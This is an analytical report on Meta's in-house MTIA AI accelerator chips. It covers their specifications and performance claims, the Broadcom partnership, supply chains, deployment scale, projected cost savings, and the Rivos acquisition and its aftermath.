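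A rack of 72 chips forms one scale-up domain, compared with 16 chips for MTIA 300, and each chip can exchange 1.2 TB per second with the others. Meta can spread a large model over the whole rack, whose memory delivers about 680 TB per second in total. The rack's cooling system circulates liquid but releases the heat into the air, so Meta can install the rack in older data centres that have no liquid supply.

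Meta still intends the chip to run recommendation models, and added two kinds of cache for embedding rows. Meta says MTIA 400's performance is competitive with leading commercial products, but does not name them. The speeds above are peak specifications, and MTIA 100 delivered only a few percent of its peak on real models.

### MTIA 450 and 500

Meta designed its next two chips mainly for generative AI inference. It considers HBM bandwidth the most important factor in that work. MTIA 450 has twice the HBM bandwidth of MTIA 400 and 75% higher MX4 speed. Meta also added circuits for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention includes a step called softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into proportions. Matrix-multiplication circuits cannot compute exponentials, so softmax takes up a growing share of the time as those circuits get faster.

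MTIA 450 can also combine different low-precision formats in one calculation without first converting the numbers in software. It is six times as fast in MX4, a 4-bit format, as in 16-bit arithmetic. Halving the length of the numbers normally doubles the speed, which would make MX4 only four times as fast, so Meta has favoured 4-bit work more than the format alone would explain.

MTIA 500 will have four smaller compute chiplets in a 2×2 arrangement. It will have 50% more HBM bandwidth than MTIA 450 and process MX4 data 43% faster. Its memory will hold up to 516 GB, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts internally developed AI chips for inference workloads* (2026). That is 2.4 times the capacity of MTIA 300's memory.

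Meta was testing MTIA 450 by September 2026. In *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, 杨 reported that Meta received the first 12 samples on 1 September and ran its own models on them the same day. The samples performed within 2–3% of Meta's simulations. Yee Jiun Song, a vice president of engineering at Meta, said the tests had revealed no obvious design flaws but that months of debugging and tuning remained. MTIA 500 was still being designed. Gestión's *Meta alista su propio chip de IA, así será “Astrid”* (2026), citing the news agency Bloomberg, said Meta would finish the design in about a month.

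### Is the new chip 25 times as fast?

Meta says compute rises 25-fold from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500, and HBM bandwidth 4.5-fold. The table shows the peak speeds behind these claims. Several figures are calculated from Meta's percentage increases, and the 8-bit speed of MTIA 450 is an estimate that assumes it is twice the chip's 16-bit speed.

| Chip | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 8-bit speed (PFLOPS) | 4-bit speed (PFLOPS) |
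|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | 6.2 | 1.2 | none |
| MTIA 400 | 9.4 | 6 | 12 |
| MTIA 450 | 19 | about 7 | 21 |
| MTIA 500 | 28 | 10 | 30 |

The 25-fold figure compares MTIA 500's 4-bit speed with MTIA 300's 8-bit speed. Meta discloses this, and MTIA 300 has no 4-bit hardware. With 8-bit numbers on both chips, the increase is 8.3-fold. A model would get the full 25-fold increase in peak speed only if it could move from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic without losing too much accuracy.

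Most of the gain in 8-bit speed comes with MTIA 400. From MTIA 400 to MTIA 500, 8-bit speed rises by only two-thirds while HBM bandwidth triples, as expected of chips designed to generate tokens.

The new chips also use far more power. SiliconANGLE reports that the most advanced of the four uses 1,700 watts, compared with 90 for MTIA 200. Per watt, MTIA 500 has only about 1.5 times MTIA 200's peak 8-bit speed, but about seven times its memory bandwidth.

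### A new chip every six months

Chip designers have to guess which models people will run when the chip is ready, often two years later, and they risk guessing wrong. Meta designed MTIA 200, for example, before ChatGPT came out. Meta now aims to release a new chip roughly every six months, so that its designers don't have to predict as far ahead and a wrong guess does less harm.

Meta saves time by reusing parts. It can improve the compute chiplet without redesigning the network chiplets, and can make each kind with the manufacturing process that suits it. In MTIA 300, for example, the compute chiplet uses a 3-nanometre process and the network chiplets use an older 5-nanometre one. MTIA 400, 450 and 500 also use the same chassis, rack and network, so Meta can put new chips into racks it has already designed.

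The actual pace may be slower, because Meta now expects MTIA 450 in the first half of 2027 and MTIA 500 at the end of that year, which could leave almost a year between them. ServeTheHome reports that MTIA 500 will move towards scale-up domains of more than 72 chips, which may require changes to the shared network.

### Moving models from chip to chip

Meta introduces new chips often, so its software is designed to spare engineers from rewriting every model for each one. PyTorch records a model's operations as a graph. A compiler then looks for operations it can combine and generates Triton kernels for them. Further compilers translate these kernels into instructions for the particular chip. The software layers above these chip-specific compilers can stay largely the same between generations, and Meta runs some production models on GPUs and MTIA chips at the same time.

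For language models, Meta uses vLLM, an open-source program that manages requests from many users. A plug-in replaces some important operations, such as attention, with kernels written for MTIA. This lets Meta's chips use features that others have built into vLLM. One is continuous batching, which adds new requests to a batch as soon as earlier ones finish. Another uses separate groups of chips for reading prompts and for generating answers.

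Meta says that models can run on the chips without being rewritten for MTIA, but getting them to run well is harder. One major ad model needed eight months of tuning on MTIA 200. To speed up part of this work, Meta has built TritorX, which, like KernelEvolve, is a system of AI agents that writes kernels. An expert can need eight weeks for a single kernel, almost a third of the six months between new chips.

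## Who builds the chips, how many are in use, and what did buying Rivos add?

Three companies build the MTIA chips, which Meta calls "homegrown". Meta decides which models a chip has to run and defines its architecture, including how the processing elements work and how much memory they share. Broadcom, an American chip company, helps with the detailed design, the packaging and the networking. TSMC manufactures the chips. Meta has not published exactly how it and Broadcom divide the design work.

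Packaging and networking matter much more for the newer chips, because each one combines several chiplets and stacks of HBM in one package and has to exchange far more data with other chips. MTIA 400 chips connect to each other over Ethernet, one of Broadcom's specialities.

### The Broadcom agreement

On 14 April 2026, Meta and Broadcom announced that they would develop several more generations of MTIA together. Meta committed to more than 1 gigawatt (GW) of the chips as the "first phase" of a rollout of several gigawatts (Meta, 2026). The agreement runs through 2029, according to TechSpot. Broadcom said the chips would be the first AI chips made on a 2-nanometre process.

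Companies now often measure AI hardware by the electricity it needs. In *Meta just committed 1 gigawatt of custom AI chips with Broadcom*, devtake estimates that one gigawatt would power about 750,000 American homes. If each chip drew 1,700 watts, the figure SiliconANGLE gave for the most advanced MTIA, one gigawatt would power at most 590,000 chips. The real number would be lower because host CPUs, switches and cooling also need power.

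Meta's announcement gives neither a price nor a date for reaching the first gigawatt. devtake expects several gigawatts by 2027, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised them only "over time".

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had been on Meta's board for two years. He agreed to leave because of the size of the deal, and will instead advise Meta on its chip roadmap, from which Broadcom earns money.

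### Suppliers that Meta still needs

Using its own chips makes Meta less dependent on the prices and delivery schedules of Nvidia and AMD. But Meta still depends just as much on TSMC, which makes both the MTIA chips and the two companies' main AI GPUs. If TSMC had to cut production, Meta could run short of both at the same time.

Memory is a newer problem, because MTIA 300 was the first chip in the family to use HBM. TrendForce, a market research firm, lists 288 GB for each MTIA 400 or 450, a third more than MTIA 300 has. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM, and they also supply Nvidia and AMD. In March 2026, Yee Jiun Song, the Meta vice president in charge of the chips, told CNBC that Meta was "absolutely worried about HBM supply", though he believed it had secured enough for its plans. He would not say whether Meta had signed long-term contracts.

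By July, Meta had signed multi-year agreements with Samsung for memory chips, Sandisk for flash storage and Sumitomo Electric for fibre-optic equipment, according to an internal memo described in the Reuters report *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* (Paul, Cherney and Nellis, 2026). The report does not specify whether Samsung's memory chips include HBM.

Meta may also be looking for alternatives to Broadcom. *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google* (Liu, 2026) cites industry sources who name Qualcomm, Arm and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek among Meta's partners, but who expect Broadcom to remain a key one. Wccftech reported that Meta had asked MediaTek to develop a 2-nanometre inference chip, but it is not clear what became of that project. Meta credits Broadcom with all four chips it announced in March 2026.

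### How many chips are in use

In March 2026, Meta said it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips for inference, on both ordinary posts and ads. It didn't give an exact number or a breakdown by generation. Most of them are probably MTIA 200s, since Meta reportedly cancelled the large rollout of MTIA 100 and uses MTIA 300 for training. That month, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told an investor conference that Meta had used its own chips "at the most scale" for ranking and recommendation, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Develop Custom Chips to Train Its AI Models* (2026).

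MTIA 200 is a small chip. Half a million of them, each running at its 85-watt limit, would draw about 43 megawatts. Even if the other server components doubled that, the total would be less than a tenth of the 1 gigawatt that Meta has promised to install with Broadcom. So the agreement is for a much larger MTIA programme than the one Meta had been running. It is also mostly for a different purpose, generative AI.

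### Iris, Arke and Astrid

Press reports often use Meta's code names for the chips:

| Code name | Chip | Latest reported status | Meta's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | MTIA 400 | Tests finished by July 2026 | Production from September 2026 |
| Arke | MTIA 450 | Samples in testing, September 2026 | Deployment in the first half of 2027 |
| Astrid | MTIA 500 | Design almost finished, September 2026 | Deployment at the end of 2027 |

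The names Arke and Astrid come from Bloomberg's reporting, which Gestión carried. According to Paul and colleagues, Meta had unveiled Iris in March under its technical name, along with three other chips. The four were MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500. MTIA 300 was already in production in March, and MTIA 450 and 500 are Arke and Astrid. That leaves MTIA 400 as Iris. *Meta Unveils Four Custom AI Chips*, an article on the March announcement, also matches Iris to MTIA 400.

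Press reports also count the generations differently. *Meta’s Custom AI Chip Timeline Just Got More Interesting* (Curry, 2026) calls Iris the fourth chip, which is right if MTIA 100 is the first. *Meta’s New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026) calls Arke the third generation, although Arke comes after Iris, so its count presumably starts with MTIA 300.

According to the memo that Reuters saw, testing of Iris took only six weeks and found no major problems, and Meta planned to start manufacturing the chip in September. Curry inferred from this that Meta would deploy Iris ahead of schedule. But Wccftech, citing the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, reported that Meta had once planned to mass-produce Iris by the end of 2025. If so, Iris was about nine months behind that plan, even if it was ahead of a revised schedule.

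There seems to be no public confirmation that production began in September. Meta presented MTIA 400 at the Hot Chips conference in August, but ServeTheHome's account of the talk covers the design, not the manufacturing schedule. Even if TSMC started on time, Meta would need some months to receive the chips, build them into racks and start using them.

Arke is at an earlier stage. Abdullahi writes that engineers ran models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, as well as Meta's own, on the first samples. That is a useful early check, but engineers can't tell much from a dozen samples about how many usable chips TSMC will be able to make. Meta expects to deploy Astrid on a larger scale than Arke, according to 信報財經新聞's *Meta:明年上半年將部署AI晶片Arke*. Song told reporters that he expected the new chips to beat Nvidia's on performance per watt and per dollar, but nobody can check that until Meta has used them for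 real work.

### MTIA's share of Meta's computing

According to the same memo, Meta planned to deploy 7 GW of computing infrastructure in 2026 and double that to 14 GW in 2027. These figures cover all of Meta's computing, including GPUs, not only MTIA.

If Meta installed all of the first gigawatt in its Broadcom agreement by the end of 2027, MTIA would account for about 7% of the 14 GW. Its share could be higher if later phases start quickly, or lower if the first phase takes until 2028 or 2029.

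Meta has ordered far more GPUs than MTIA chips. By April 2026 it had committed to buying millions of Nvidia's chips and 6 GW of AMD's GPUs, according to devtake. The AMD order alone was about six times the size of the first MTIA commitment. Meta disclosed the AMD agreement, worth $100 billion according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference*, two weeks before presenting its MTIA roadmap.

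GPUs have also caused Meta trouble. Adopting the latest ones at Meta's size "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time", according to the memo. *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026), a critical article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, blames some of the trouble on Meta's habit of ordering non-standard versions.

Nvidia's standard GB200 system has two GPUs for every CPU. Meta ordered a version with one GPU per CPU, because recommendation models can use the CPUs' extra memory for their embedding tables. It also had to spread 72 GPUs over two racks instead of one, which required twice as many switches. Ma and colleagues calculate that this raised the total cost of ownership by 14%, and say that Meta's language-model teams benefited little. Meta went back to the standard design for the next generation.

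Meta has now ordered a special version of AMD's MI450. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, has confirmed that it exists. Ma and colleagues report that it has half the standard chip's computing silicon and half its stacks of HBM, with eight layers of memory per stack instead of twelve. That would leave it with about a third of the memory. They think this is a terrible choice for generative AI, and write that TBD Lab, one of Meta's AI research groups, would much rather have Nvidia's forthcoming Rubin GPUs.

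Their criticism is strongest for language models. A machine that costs 14% more could still be the better buy for recommendation models if they do need the extra memory, and these models still bring in most of Meta's money by choosing its ads. But Zuckerberg has told engineers that their systems must work for the whole business, which is hard to do with one machine. MTIA 300 could help by taking over more of the training of recommendation models, which would give Meta less reason to order GPUs adapted to them.

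### Could MTIA save $8.5 billion in 2027?

Bank of America estimated that Meta could save about $8.5 billion in 2027 by using its own chips instead of buying them from other companies. The bank assumed that Meta would install 5 to 6 GW of its own capacity that year for about $200 billion, that chips would make up 60% of the cost, and that MTIA would be about 40% cheaper than the alternatives (Duprey, 2026, *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027*).

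Duprey writes that multiplying these figures gives the $8.5 billion, but the result is $48 billion, which is 40% of the $120 billion that chips would cost. The bank must also have assumed that MTIA would replace only some of the GPUs, and that share has to be about 18% to get $8.5 billion. Since 18% of 5 to 6 GW is 0.9 to 1.1 GW, the bank may have assumed that Meta would install its first gigawatt of Broadcom-designed chips in 2027.

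This makes the estimate more believable than it first looks, but it depends heavily on the schedule. If Meta installed only half a gigawatt of MTIA in 2027, the saving would fall to around $4 billion. The 40% discount is also uncertain. It is close to the 44% lower TCO that Meta reported for MTIA 200, but that figure was for recommendation models on a cheap chip without HBM. Hock Tan, who sells custom chips, has gone further and told investors that they beat GPUs at half the cost.

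### What Rivos made, and why Meta bought it

In September 2025, news broke that Meta was buying Rivos, a Californian startup founded in 2021. Rivos was developing server chips that combined RISC-V CPUs with a GPU-like accelerator. Meta said its work on custom chips was progressing quickly and that the purchase would speed it up. The deal has since closed. Ma and colleagues put the price at more than $2.5 billion.

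Unlike MTIA, Rivos's accelerator used SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), the method Nvidia's GPUs use to run many threads at once. People used to GPUs would find such a chip easier to program than MTIA. That was a real attraction for Meta, whose engineers have spent a long time tuning models for MTIA. Meta was already licensing Rivos's technology for a future chip when it decided to buy the company.

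Rivos could also have helped Meta do without Broadcom. Its engineers knew how to manage a chip's manufacturing and testing directly with a factory, which the industry calls customer-owned tooling. Ma and colleagues think Meta overpaid for this, because it could have built such a team for perhaps $100 million a year. At that rate, the purchase price would fund the team for 25 years. Buying a ready-made team would have saved time, but Meta hasn't used it to leave Broadcom. Less than a year after the deal, Meta committed to Broadcom through 2029.

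### Olympus, Phoebe and the layoffs

Meta intended to use Rivos's GPU technology in a chip called Olympus. According to Ma and colleagues, Meta cancelled Olympus after the deal closed because the package and the system around it were too ambitious and the software was far from ready. Meta is keeping its existing architecture through a future MTIA 600. It has also started another chip with Rivos technology, Phoebe, which is due to tape out (go to the factory as a finished design) in 2028. Some of Meta's staff expect the company to cancel Phoebe too.

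Meta expects to take a little over a year to get MTIA 500 from finished design into data centres. If Phoebe took as long, it would go into use in 2029 at the earliest, nearly four years after Meta agreed to buy Rivos.

Much of the Rivos team may be gone by then. Ma and colleagues report that Meta let go about 30% of the Rivos engineers who had joined it. Mark Hayter, one of Rivos's founders, has left, and several others moved to a new chip startup, Nuvacore, after receiving their first Meta shares in May 2026. Meta had wanted only the accelerator and GPU team, but Rivos's founders insisted on selling the whole company, so Meta probably always intended to cut some of the jobs. The layoffs therefore don't necessarily mean that Meta had lost interest in the technology.

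The engineers who stayed seem to have had a difficult time. Managers of existing chip teams split them up to enlarge their own groups, and Meta's longer-serving staff resented the newcomers' higher pay and titles. Some former employees told SemiAnalysis that Song had pushed for the purchase against the wishes of people under him.

This account relies partly on unnamed current and former employees, some of whom may have a grievance, and it appears in an article arguing that Meta's infrastructure teams are badly run. Other reporting supports small parts of it. Wccftech, citing DigiTimes, also reported that Meta planned Olympus as the chip after Iris, to be made on TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Reuters reported in March 2026, in a story published as *Meta Plans 4 New In-House Chips for Data Center Eco-System*, that Meta had struggled to make a chip for training generative AI models. Neither report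 confirms the price, the reason for cancelling Olympus or the size of the layoffs.

Before these events, Meta said its chip work was progressing quickly. That is still fairly accurate for the MTIA chips developed with Broadcom, which have kept moving towards production. But none of the four chips on Meta's current roadmap is known to use Rivos's GPU technology, and Meta still wants a chip that can train its largest models, which Li said in March 2026 it planned to develop.
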